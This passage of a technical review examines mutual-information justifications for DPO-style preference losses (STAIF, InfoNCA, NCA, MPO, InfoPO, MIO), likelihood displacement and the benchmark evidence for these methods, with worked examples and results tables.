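The InfoNCE loss for picking out the judge's label is then the DPO loss.

This version avoids all three problems in the original. The critic depends on the label, because the label determines which response's score it returns. The loss needs no sampled negatives, because there are only two labels and the softmax includes both. The missing $\log 2$ is the entropy of the label, so the result is the earlier valid bound on the label's information given both responses.

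The repair keeps Xiao and colleagues' binary label, their conditioning on the prompt and their use of the log-ratio as the score, but it no longer uses the single response as the variable. Lv and colleagues' KL divergence between preferred responses and the mixture is worth keeping, under its own name, as a measure of how distinctive the preferred responses are. Their corollary about reasoning and their diagnosis of high variance don't follow from either quantity.

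## Do more rejected responses help because they tighten the bound?

Hong and colleagues train on one good response and three bad ones per instruction, and explain in three steps why this works better than using a single bad one. First, their loss equals InfoNCE. Second, InfoNCE optimises a lower bound on the mutual information between an instruction and a correct response, and more bad responses tighten that bound. Third, the tighter bound leads to "more robust learning of constraint satisfaction patterns". The first step is correct, but the second fails for their data, and the third would be doubtful even if the second held. The improvement looks real, so it needs another explanation.

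### Where more negatives do tighten the bound

Suppose users request formal and casual summaries equally often, and the writer always complies. The requested tone and the tone of the summary then share one bit of information, or 0.693 nats.

Under InfoNCE's original sampling scheme, the negatives are responses to other requests, so about half of them have the right tone by chance. The best critic can rule out only those with the wrong tone, and its loss is the average logarithm of the number of candidates that remain. By our calculation, $\log K$ minus the loss is 0.347 nats with two candidates, 0.541 with four and 0.661 with sixteen. The true mutual information stays at 0.693 nats as the estimate rises towards it, so more negatives tighten the bound here.

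### How STAIF makes its negatives

The STAIF dataset has 31,088 instructions with an average of 7.8 constraints each. About 47% of the constraints are "soft" ones such as tone, which take judgement to assess, and the rest are "hard" ones that a script can check. For each instruction, a language model writes three altered versions. One drops half of the soft constraints, one drops all of them, and one reverses their meaning. In the paper's example of a reversal, a request for a formal summary becomes a request for a humorous and casual one. A model then answers the altered versions, and its answers become the rejected responses to the original instruction.

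The theorem needs negatives drawn without regard to the instruction, but STAIF's all attempt the same task as the positive. To see what this does to the bound, return to the two tones and let every negative have the reversed one. The critic can now identify the positive every time, so the loss can fall to zero:

| Candidates $K$ | Estimate with random tones (nats) | Estimate with reversed tones (nats) | True information (nats) |
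|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.541 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| 16 | 0.661 | 2.773 | 0.693 |

With reversed tones, the estimate is $\log K$. As $K$ grows, it passes the true value and keeps rising, so it isn't a lower bound on anything about the tone. This example exaggerates STAIF's scheme, which reverses the constraints in only one of its three negatives, but the other two also depend on the instruction.

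The negative written without soft constraints comes closest to what the theorem requires. Suppose we want to bound the mutual information between the soft constraints and the response, given the task and the hard constraints. The correct negatives would then be responses to the same task under other soft constraints, drawn at random, and a response written without any soft constraints is a rough substitute. But the proof also requires all the negatives to come from one distribution, and STAIF's come from three.

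### A new labelling problem for each K

For preference data, the valid bound is on the information that the shuffled responses give about a label, which is the position of the preferred response. This information is at least $\log K$ minus the loss, where $K$ is the number of responses. Changing $K$ changes the label, so the bounds for two and four candidates apply to different quantities.

Suppose a judge prefers one response to any of the others in 80% of pairwise comparisons, and the others are equally good. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the judge picks the best of $K$ responses with probability $4/(K+3)$:

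| Candidates $K$ | Ceiling, $\log K$ (nats) | Lowest possible loss (nats) | Information about the label (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 1.386 | 1.154 | 0.233 |
| 8 | 2.079 | 1.894 | 0.186 |
| 16 | 2.773 | 2.653 | 0.120 |

The information rises at first and then falls, because having many equally good rejected responses makes the judge's choice harder to predict. In every row, a policy with the correct implicit reward makes the bound exact. As with pairs, any gap comes from the policy's error, so extra candidates don't close it, unlike the extra negatives in the tone example.

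STAIF's labels have no noise of this kind, because the construction method determines which response is preferred. A policy that separates the responses perfectly therefore reaches a bound of 0.693 nats with one negative and 1.386 with three. The bound doubles only because the list grows from two responses to four. This increase can't drive learning by itself, since $\log K$ is a constant with no gradient.

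### Do tighter bounds give better models?

Even in representation learning, where the bound can be valid, tightening it doesn't reliably help. Tschannen and colleagues tested this on their split images of handwritten digits by changing the critic. A more flexible critic can only improve the bound, because it can come closer to the true density ratio. They compared a bilinear critic, which multiplies the two encodings through a single matrix, with two critics built from small neural networks, one that processed the encodings separately and one that processed them together.

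The critic that took both encodings as input together gave the tightest NWJ bound and the worst features. A linear classifier on those features barely beat one on raw pixels, which scored about 85%. The bilinear critic gave the loosest NWJ bound, but a classifier on its features clearly beat the one on pixels. With InfoNCE, all three critics came close to the ceiling of $\log 128 \approx 4.85$ nats, yet their features differed in much the same way.

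In another test, convolutional encoders, which look for local patterns in an image, produced clearly better features than fully connected encoders trained to reach the same value of the bound, either 2 or 4 nats. Both kinds reached about 94% accuracy when trained directly on the digit labels, so the difference was not due only to what each could represent.

These experiments varied the critic and the encoder, not the number of negatives. Tschannen and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on the effect of that number as mixed. Several teams had found that more negatives helped, but Arora and colleagues showed in 2019, through theory and experiments, that they can also hurt. One possible reason is that a larger random sample contains more false negatives.

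Tschannen and colleagues suggest reading InfoNCE instead as metric learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together and different items far apart. Under this reading, a simple critic makes sense as a measure of distance, and the choice of negatives becomes central. Later results fit this reading. In Wang and Liu's image experiments, results improved greatly when they kept only the nearest negatives, and Ryu and colleagues' more accurate estimator of mutual information did not produce better features. Poole and colleagues had left open whether maximising mutual information works better than other objectives for learning features.

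### The ablation in STAIF

Hong and colleagues tested their choice by training with one negative and with several. They used two base models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Tulu3-8B-SFT. Stage 1 of their method is the preference training, and Stage 2 is reinforcement learning on the hard constraints. IFEval and IFBench check with scripts whether responses obey their instructions, and IFBench's constraints differ substantially from those in the training data. On CFBench, GPT-4.1 is the judge. The table averages each benchmark's published scores and adds the paper's ordinary DPO run on the same dataset:

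| Model and benchmark | Ordinary DPO | Stage 1, one negative | Stage 1, several | Both stages, one negative | Both stages, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, IFEval | 82.6 | 81.7 | 83.6 | 87.9 | 89.8 |
| Qwen, IFBench | 37.7 | 37.2 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 47.1 |
| Qwen, CFBench | 60.3 | 59.7 | 61.7 | 60.7 | 64.7 |
| Tulu, IFEval | 82.6 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 89.6 | 92.0 |
| Tulu, IFBench | 35.6 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 50.5 | 52.7 |
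| Tulu, CFBench | 47.7 | 46.3 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.0 |

Several negatives score higher in every row, by 1.7 to 4.5 points. They also score higher on all 44 individual scores behind these averages, but those scores overlap heavily because many come from grading the same responses by both a strict and a loose standard. Each result comes from a single training run. Hong and colleagues used IFEval to choose which checkpoint to keep, so the other two benchmarks are better evidence. Compared with ordinary DPO, the Stage 1 gain is smaller, at 1.0 to 4.0 points.

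They add that the effect should be strongest on unfamiliar constraints such as those in IFBench, where they think generalisation needs tighter estimates of mutual information. After Stage 1, the gain is indeed larger on IFBench than on IFEval, but after both stages it is no larger for either model.

The ablation also changes more than the number of negatives. The paper doesn't specify which of the three negatives the single-negative runs kept. If it was the reversed one, those runs didn't include a response that ignored only half of the soft constraints, which is probably the hardest kind to reject. With three negatives, the model also trains on four responses per instruction instead of two, so about twice as much text. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't tune the number or the construction of the negatives.

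### Four rated responses against pairs

Chen and colleagues offer a better comparison, because they ran several losses on the same UltraFeedback responses. They started from one fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Ordinary DPO used the top-rated response and a random other one. Two variants used all four responses but still compared them in pairs, and InfoNCA put all four into one softmax. In the last column, human judges compared each model's answers with those of ordinary DPO:

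| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.60% | 50.0% |
| DPO, best response paired with each of the others | 7.22 | 91.60% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA, all four at once | 7.63 | 92.35% | 56.9% |

InfoNCA leads on both benchmarks, but it differs from the DPO versions in more than the number of candidates. It also uses the ratings themselves, while the DPO versions use them only to order each pair. How much the ratings add is unclear. If they enter the loss on their original scale, the default $\alpha$ makes the soft labels nearly deterministic, and InfoNCA's loss is then almost the same as STAIF's, except when ratings tie.

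The second row is the most informative comparison because it uses the same winner and the same three losers as InfoNCA, but in three separate losses, each with a ceiling of $\log 2$. Human judges liked this version slightly more than InfoNCA, but it came last on MT-Bench. The extra responses seem able to help without a larger $K$, but the results differ too much between measures to settle which loss is better.

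Using all six pairs did not help. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a guarantee that such training finds the ideal policy. The noise-free labels probably matter too, because a pair of responses rated 5 and 6 pushes the policy to widen the margin without limit, just as a pair rated 1 and 10 does.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of candidates, always keeping the top-rated response. InfoNCA's MT-Bench score rose from 7.38 with two candidates to 7.59 with three and 7.63 with four. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 90.7% to 90.2%, then rose to 92.4%. Their other method, NCA, rose from 7.32 to 7.33 and then 7.52 on MT-Bench. NCA classifies one response at a time, so its loss has no $K$-way choice and no $\log K$ ceiling. It still gained 0.20 points from the extra responses, almost as much as InfoNCA's 0.25, and a tighter InfoNCE bound can't easily explain that gain.

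Their own first explanation is that their methods use all the information in the dataset. Their second is that more candidates improve the estimate of the partition function $Z(x)$, although at a very small $\alpha$ the top-rated response dominates that estimate.

In recommender systems, *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* reports that its loss with several negatives beat all the baselines on three datasets, including traditional and language-model-based recommenders. The loss also gave preferred items higher implicit rewards than DPO did. The paper attributes these gains to hard negatives, which receive larger gradients. It also notes that each added negative increases the computation needed for training, and that limited computing resources kept the study from fully exploring larger numbers. If the negatives are items drawn at random according to their overall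 popularity, recommendation is closer to InfoNCE's original sampling than STAIF is. The method's success in that setting is little evidence about rejected responses to the same prompt.

### Sets of good and bad responses

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, compare a whole set of preferred responses with a whole set of rejected ones. Their loss, MPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\sum_{y\in Y^+} e^{\beta h(x,y)}}{\sum_{y\in Y^+} e^{\beta h(x,y)} + \sum_{y\in Y^-} e^{\beta h(x,y)}}\right]$$

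where $Y^+$ contains the responses with above-average ratings and $Y^-$ contains the rest. With one response in each set, this is DPO. A weighted version, W-MPO, gives more influence to responses whose ratings are far from the average.

The label here is which of two sets the judge preferred. It has only two values, so by the same argument as for a single pair, MPO's bound on the label information can't exceed $\log 2$, however many responses the sets contain. If a higher ceiling were what helped, MPO should do worse than a loss that picks the best response out of four. Gupta and colleagues tested both on UltraFeedback with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The first two columns of results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last two are win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical problems:

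| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3 | Arena-Hard, Mistral | Arena-Hard, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 16.6% | 16.9% | 12.7% | 18.5% |
| DPO, all pairs | 14.9% | 16.3% | 8.8% | 13.7% |
| InfoNCA | 14.8% | 15.9% | 9.7% | 14.8% |
| Best response against the rest | 15.2% | 17.3% | 10.1% | 15.9% |
| MPO | 18.4% | 18.4% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| W-MPO | 20.3% | 20.1% | 12.8% | 18.5% |

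The fourth row uses the same kind of loss as STAIF, with three negatives. It scored below ordinary DPO in three of the four columns and below MPO in all four. Based on the ceiling, we would expect the opposite. The differences on AlpacaEval 2 are small compared with the standard errors of about 1.4 points that Gupta and colleagues report for similar models. The table is weak evidence that three negatives hurt, but it doesn't support the claim that they help whenever the loss has the form of InfoNCE.

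It also contradicts Chen and colleagues, who found that InfoNCA outperformed DPO on the same dataset. The two teams used different starting models, settings and versions of AlpacaEval, and each found its own method best.

Gupta and colleagues' other experiments suggest that extra responses help when the loss is suited to using them. When a Llama-3 model generated its own training responses, MPO's results improved steadily as the number of responses per prompt rose from two to eight. On Mistral, MPO with 25% of the training data beat DPO with 50% on length-controlled win rate. MPO also stayed ahead when both methods had the same training time, even though each MPO step takes longer.

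The theoretical explanation for MPO doesn't involve mutual information. It is a proof that the expected error in an attribute of the trained model, such as the average length of its responses, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of preferred responses per prompt. However, the proof assumes that the trained model reproduces the average of its preferred samples. Supervised fine-tuning would do this, but there is no reason to expect it from the MPO loss. Without that assumption, the proof establishes only that an average over more samples is less noisy.

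### Other reasons why more responses could help

Less noise in the gradient could matter even with a loss like STAIF's. At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so a softmax over one winner and three losers raises the winner's log-probability with a weight of $3/4$ and lowers each loser's with a weight of $1/4$. The gradient is therefore proportional to the winner's contribution minus the average of the losers'. If the contributions are independent and equally noisy, we calculate that the variance of this difference is a third lower with three losers than with one.

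Averaging three separate DPO losses gives a gradient in the same direction at this point, but two-thirds as long. So pairwise training can also get the early benefit of extra responses. The two gradients point in different directions only later, when the log-ratios spread out and the softmax begins to concentrate on the hardest rejected responses.

Extra rejected responses also raise the chance of including a hard negative. If one rejected response in five is good enough to teach the policy something new, 20% of prompts will have a useful negative when there is one per prompt, and 49% will have at least one when there are three. In STAIF, the three negatives are deliberately different, so a model that sees all of them learns from one response that half ignores the constraints, one that fully ignores them and one that contradicts them.

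More rejected responses could also help because they add data, since four responses contain more text to learn from than two. MPO's result with 25% of the data is evidence against this being the whole explanation, because four responses to a quarter of the prompts is the same number of responses as two to half of them. Several responses to the same prompt may be more useful than the same number spread over more prompts, since comparing them holds the task fixed.

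An experiment on STAIF's data could separate these possibilities by training one single-negative model on each kind of negative, and another on all three as separate pairs, with the same total computation as the four-way softmax. If the model trained on pairs did as well as the softmax model, the larger $K$ would be irrelevant. If the softmax model did better, that still wouldn't show that the tighter bound was the reason, because the softmax also weights the rejected responses differently.

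## Do other contrastive estimators keep the preferred response from losing probability?

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the preferred response's own probability during preference training. Xiao and colleagues and Lv and colleagues wrote the two papers that derive DPO from mutual information, and both groups try to prevent this fall by replacing the estimator they see in DPO with another. The resulting losses are InfoPO and MIO, respectively. Chen and colleagues had already proposed a different remedy, NCA. All three groups report that the preferred response keeps more of its probability than under DPO. However, two of the three losses are identical, and their effect on the preferred response has little to do with how well they estimate mutual information.

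### Equal losses for very different policies

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives 40% to the preferred one, 40% to the rejected one and 20% to a third that no judge has seen. Here are two policies that training could produce:

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen | Log-ratio margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| First | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | $\ln 4$ |
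| Second | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | $\ln 4$ |

Both trained policies make the preferred response four times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same DPO loss at any $\beta$. Under the second policy, the preferred response has lost four-fifths of its probability.

More comparisons would distinguish the two policies. With $\beta = 1$, the first policy predicts that the preferred response beats the unseen one 62% of the time, and the second predicts 4%. If judges compared all three responses often enough, only one set of log-ratios would fit their choices. A loss that depends only on the margin therefore permits displacement when the data lack some of these comparisons, but it doesn't cause displacement by itself.

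A preferred response can rightly lose probability, because it is only the better of the two responses compared and others may be better still. In the first worked example, the responses A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the RLHF solution lowers B from 30% to 27% because C is better, even though judges prefer B to A.

### Why the probability falls in practice

If every response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent on a single pair could not lower the preferred response's probability. Each DPO update would raise the preferred response's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the unseen one's unchanged. When the margin reached $\ln 4$, the preferred response would have a probability of 67%, and the rejected and unseen responses would each have 17%.

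A neural network can't adjust each response's score separately, because the responses share parameters. Suppose increasing one parameter by 1 raises the preferred response's score by 1 and the unseen response's by 3, but leaves the rejected response's unchanged. DPO increases this parameter because that widens the margin. At a margin of $\ln 4$, the preferred, rejected and unseen responses have probabilities of 11%, 3% and 86%, close to the second policy in the table.

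Shared wording makes this kind of spillover more likely. If two solutions to a mathematics problem are identical for the first 50 tokens, those tokens contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel in the margin. DPO therefore has no term that keeps them probable, but updates aimed at the later tokens can still change their probabilities. Xiao and colleagues name shared tokens as a cause, citing 2024 work by Pal and colleagues. Lv and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which Yan and colleagues found that such tokens make the gradients of the two responses interfere. In their paraphrase test, Razin and colleagues measured how training on one response affected another and found that training on "Yes" made "Sure" less likely.

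Lv and colleagues also reran a small experiment designed by Yan and colleagues. A three-layer network chose among 10 responses to each of 4 prompts, and two of the responses never appeared in the training pairs. When the preferred and rejected responses both started with moderate probabilities, DPO lowered the preferred response's probability only slightly. When the rejected response started very unlikely, DPO lowered both probabilities together. MIO did not lower both together from any of the four starting points. The network saw the same few pairs repeatedly, whereas real preference training usually makes one pass through the data.

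DPO's gradients with respect to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses are always equal in size and opposite in sign, and they shrink as the margin grows. Both papers also include an argument that the push on an unlikely rejected response becomes enormous, based on a factor of $1/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ in the gradient. Lv and colleagues get this factor by differentiating the loss with respect to the probabilities, and Xiao and colleagues by differentiating with respect to the model's parameters. The argument fails because training changes the parameters, and the parameter gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the factor cancels.

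Lv and colleagues find the same infinite derivative in MIO, where they count it as an advantage. In their formulas, the derivative of both DPO and MIO becomes infinite only if $\beta$ is below 1, but they tune MIO with $\beta$ between 5 and 10.

### NCA, from guessing the source of one response

NCA comes from noise contrastive estimation in its original, binary form. In the guessing game behind InfoNCA, the player picks out one response among several. Here the player sees a single response, which is equally likely to come from the ideal policy $\pi^*$ or from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and guesses its source. By Bayes' rule,

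$$P(y \text{ came from } \pi^*) = \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

A player who uses the score $s(x,y)$ as a guess at this log-ratio has the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\log\sigma(s(x,y))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\sigma(-s(x,y))\big]$$

The best score has no free additive constant. Adding 5 to every score leaves an InfoNCE loss unchanged, but here it would make the player attribute nearly every response to $\pi^*$.

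For rated responses, Chen and colleagues estimate the first average by importance weighting, as in InfoNCA. With two responses and a reward temperature near zero, all the weight in the first term goes to the preferred response, and both responses stand in for samples from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Setting $s = \beta h$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(\beta h_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta h_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta h_l)$$

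where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The derivative with respect to $\beta h_w$ is $\tfrac32\sigma(\beta h_w) - 1$, which is zero at $\beta h_w = \ln 2$. Below that value training raises the preferred response, and above it training lowers it. The derivative with respect to $\beta h_l$ is $\tfrac12\sigma(\beta h_l)$, so training always lowers the rejected response, with a push that fades as its log-ratio falls.

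This anchor also changes the optimum. When both responses come from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the judges are noisy, the winners and losers together make up $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The pairwise loss is then exactly that of the guessing game, with the distribution of winners in place of $\pi^*$. We calculate that at $\beta = 1$ its best policy is the distribution of preferred responses, which supervised fine-tuning on those responses would also give. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, this policy gives the best response a probability of 52%, compared with 84% under DPO.

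Chen and colleagues prove that NCA's optimum is $\pi^*$, but their proof assumes known rewards and a policy equal to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{s}$, which again means $\beta = 1$. With a smaller $\beta$, the ideal scores can be impossible to attain. In the first worked example, response C has an ideal score of 1.232. At $\beta = 0.1$, that requires a log-ratio of 12.3, which would raise C's probability from 10% to far above 100%.

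### InfoPO, from the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan estimator

The NWJ bound follows from the Donsker–Varadhan bound and the inequality $\log a \le a - 1$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P[T] - \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^T\big] + 1$$

Xiao and colleagues use the log-ratio as $T$, the preferred response as the sample from $P$ and the rejected response as the sample from $Q$. Dropping terms that don't depend on the policy leaves

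$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoPO}} = -\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The first term is the standard supervised fine-tuning loss. Its gradient with respect to the preferred response's log-probability always has magnitude 1. For the rejected response, the gradient's magnitude is $e^{h_l}$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as that response becomes less likely.

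The choice of $Q$ matters. If $y_l$ were a fresh sample from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the second term would average exactly 1 for every policy, and InfoPO would be supervised fine-tuning. With real rejected responses, the best policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{\lambda + p_-(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses, and the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example, this policy gives the best response 69%, between supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

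Xiao and colleagues claim that InfoPO minimises the KL divergence from the policy to the distribution of preferred responses, which favours concentrating on a few good answers. But in their proof, they sample $y_l$ from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the loss is then the KL divergence in the opposite direction plus a constant. That direction penalises a policy for neglecting any preferred response.

Their experiments also average the log-ratio over a response's tokens. Suppose a 200-token rejected response has lost 20 nats of log-probability. In the printed formula, the second term has shrunk from 1 to about two billionths. With averaging and $\beta = 1$, it is still $e^{-0.1} = 0.90$. The push from this term is supposed to fade and so protect the preferred response, but it hardly fades in the version they trained.

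### MIO is the pairwise NCA loss

Lv and colleagues start from the Jensen–Shannon estimator, which scores a critic $T$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}\big[-\mathrm{sp}(-T)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{product}}\big[\mathrm{sp}(T)\big], \qquad \mathrm{sp}(z) = \log(1+e^z)$$

They take the preferred response as the joint sample and an equal mixture of the preferred and rejected responses as the product sample. With $\beta h$ as the critic, the loss is

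$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MIO}} = \log\big(1+e^{-\beta h_w}\big) + \tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{\beta h_w}\big) + \tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{\beta h_l}\big)$$

Since $\log(1+e^{z}) = -\log\sigma(-z)$, each term equals the corresponding term of the pairwise NCA loss. The losses match because the Jensen–Shannon estimator is the negative loss of a classifier that tells two kinds of sample apart, and binary noise contrastive estimation trains the same classifier. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), a comparison of methods related to DPO, also gives NCA in this three-term form.

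Lv and colleagues nevertheless list NCA as a baseline and report better results for MIO. In their ICLR submission, they anticipate the objection that pairwise NCA can also raise the preferred response's reward, and answer that MIO raises it more. Because the two losses are identical, that difference must come from the training settings or chance.

The settings did differ, with $\beta$ ranging from 0.01 to 0.15 for NCA and from 5 to 10 for MIO. The paper also reports averaging log-probabilities over tokens, but doesn't specify whether this was done for every method. If only MIO used averages, a $\beta$ of 10 on a 200-token response is equivalent to 0.05 on the summed log-ratio, which is within NCA's range, so the settings differed mainly in the correction for length. If both used averages, NCA's $\beta$ was at least 33 times smaller. Its implicit rewards would then have stayed close to zero,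 where the anchor at $\ln 2$ has almost no effect.

### The same first step, then different pushes

We can now return to the two policies from the start of the section, with $\beta = 1$:

| Policy | DPO loss | NCA or MIO loss | InfoPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.916 |
| First (preferred response at 64%) | 0.223 | 1.131 | 0.846 |
| Second (preferred response at 8%) | 0.223 | 1.907 | 2.576 |

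NCA, MIO and InfoPO all penalise the second policy, and under each of them it is worse than no training.

The next table follows the gradients through training. Each cell gives the upward push on the preferred response's log-probability and the downward push on the rejected one's, without the common factor $\beta$:

| $\beta h_w$ | $\beta h_l$ | DPO | NCA or MIO | InfoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
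| 1 | 0 | 0.27 and 0.27 | −0.10 and 0.25 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.27 and 0.27 | 0.60 and 0.06 | 1.00 and 0.14 |

At the start of training, every loss pushes the preferred response up as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. The first update on each pair therefore has the same direction under every loss, and if DPO's first small step lowers the preferred response's probability, the other losses' first small step does too. The losses differ after that. In the last row, where both responses have lost probability, NCA pushes the preferred one up ten times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. DPO's pushes are the same as in the middle row because the margin is the same.

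The reported training curves fit this account. Chen and colleagues found that the likelihood of preferred responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA. Lv and colleagues found that the implicit reward of preferred responses rose under MIO and fell under DPO, IPO and ORPO. Xiao and colleagues write in their abstract that InfoPO prevents the likelihood of preferred responses from falling, but in a figure caption they claim only "less decline" than with DPO.

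ORPO's loss adds a comparison of odds to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference-training methods. A supervised term like this evidently doesn't guarantee that the preferred response's probability will rise in every run.

### Does keeping the probability improve reasoning?

Chen and colleagues tested pairwise NCA on UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning tasks, where the preferred response is often a correct solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the larger Mixtral-8×7B. The average covers eight benchmarks of reasoning, coding and mathematics:

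| Model and test | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, average | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval (coding) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, average | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, GSM-Plus | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, HumanEval | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |

DPO damaged the larger model, while NCA raised its average by 1.6 points. The larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning on UltraInteract's preferred responses. NCA raised the smaller model's average by 11.2 points, but much of that gain could be imitation of correct solutions, because the smaller model had not had this fine-tuning. A 7B model fine-tuned on the same responses would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

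Xiao and colleagues and Lv and colleagues both trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback pairs, and both tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Besides IPO, their baselines include four methods that need a short description:

- SLiC combines a hinge loss, which stops once the margin is wide enough, with a supervised term on the preferred response.
- CPO here means contrastive preference optimisation, which also adds a supervised term. It is unrelated to Yang and colleagues' method of the same name.
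- KTO treats each response separately as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs.
- SimPO, the variant of DPO that averages over tokens and has no reference model, also requires a minimum margin.

These are the GSM8K scores, with the Lv columns taken from the ICLR submission:

| Method | Mistral, Xiao | Mistral, Lv | Llama-3, Xiao | Llama-3, Lv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 32.29 | – | 50.26 |
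| DPO | 21.76 | 36.47 | 38.67 | 54.38 |
| IPO | 27.14 | 3.71 | 22.67 | 53.07 |
| SLiC | 33.74 | 39.73 | 48.82 | 46.22 |
| CPO | 33.06 | 31.59 | 46.93 | 52.16 |
| SimPO | 22.21 | 39.20 | 31.54 | 53.37 |
| KTO | – | 41.75 | – | 55.57 |
| NCA | – | 37.68 | – | 54.81 |
| InfoPO | 32.07 | – | 49.13 | – |
| MIO | – | 40.16 | – | 56.86 |

On Mistral, InfoPO beats DPO by 10 points but loses to SLiC and CPO. Xiao and colleagues report the same SLiC score, 33.74, on a second benchmark, so one of the two numbers may be a misprint. MIO beats DPO by 3.7 points but loses to KTO. With 1,319 test problems, the standard error of a score near 40 is about 1.3 points, so the order of KTO, MIO and SLiC could easily change in another run.

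In the main comparison, Xiao and colleagues' method leads on five of seven benchmarks with Mistral and on all seven with Llama-3. They highlight MATH, where it beats the best baseline by more than 12% with Mistral and 3.5% with Llama-3. These are relative gains, from 2.49 to 2.79 and from 4.53 to 4.69.

An instruction-tuned Llama-3, trained on pairs of the best and worst of five responses it wrote to each prompt, scored 69.75 on GSM8K with InfoPO, 67.40 with CPO and 49.81 with DPO. CPO includes a plain supervised term, so that term supplied most of the improvement over DPO. CPO also came second to InfoPO on summaries and dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4 chose InfoPO's summaries over the dataset's preferred ones 60.1% of the time, compared with 58.9% for CPO and 57.6% for DPO.

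Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and MIO led on all eight of their benchmarks, with 75.39 on GSM8K against 73.46 for DPO and 75.08 for KTO. The win on the full MATH set means little, because the MIO model scored 0.22 there but 51.36 on a selection of the hardest MATH problems, which suggests that the scoring missed nearly all the correct answers on the full set.

Their results also weaken the case that displacement ruins reasoning. All three models scored 2 to 4 points higher on GSM8K after DPO than before it, even though the preferred responses' reward fell during Mistral's training. Chen et al. and Xiao et al. both present the link between preserved likelihood and better reasoning as a hypothesis. None of the three papers changes the likelihood while holding the rest of the training fixed.

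### Why DPO scores 21.76 in one paper and 36.47 in the other

Some of this 15-point gap probably comes from how answers were scored. Lv and colleagues used a GSM8K setting called flexible extraction, which accepts answers in various formats. Xiao and colleagues don't specify how they extracted answers. A strict setting gives no credit for a correct number in the wrong format, so a model that has drifted from the expected format loses points even if its arithmetic is no worse.

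Both papers also tested on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in narrative form, and both report a score of exactly 43.65 for DPO on Mistral. This suggests the two DPO models may have been the same or nearly so, in which case the marking could explain the whole gap on GSM8K. But the match might be a coincidence, because the papers' MuSR scores for DPO on Llama-3 differ by more than a point.

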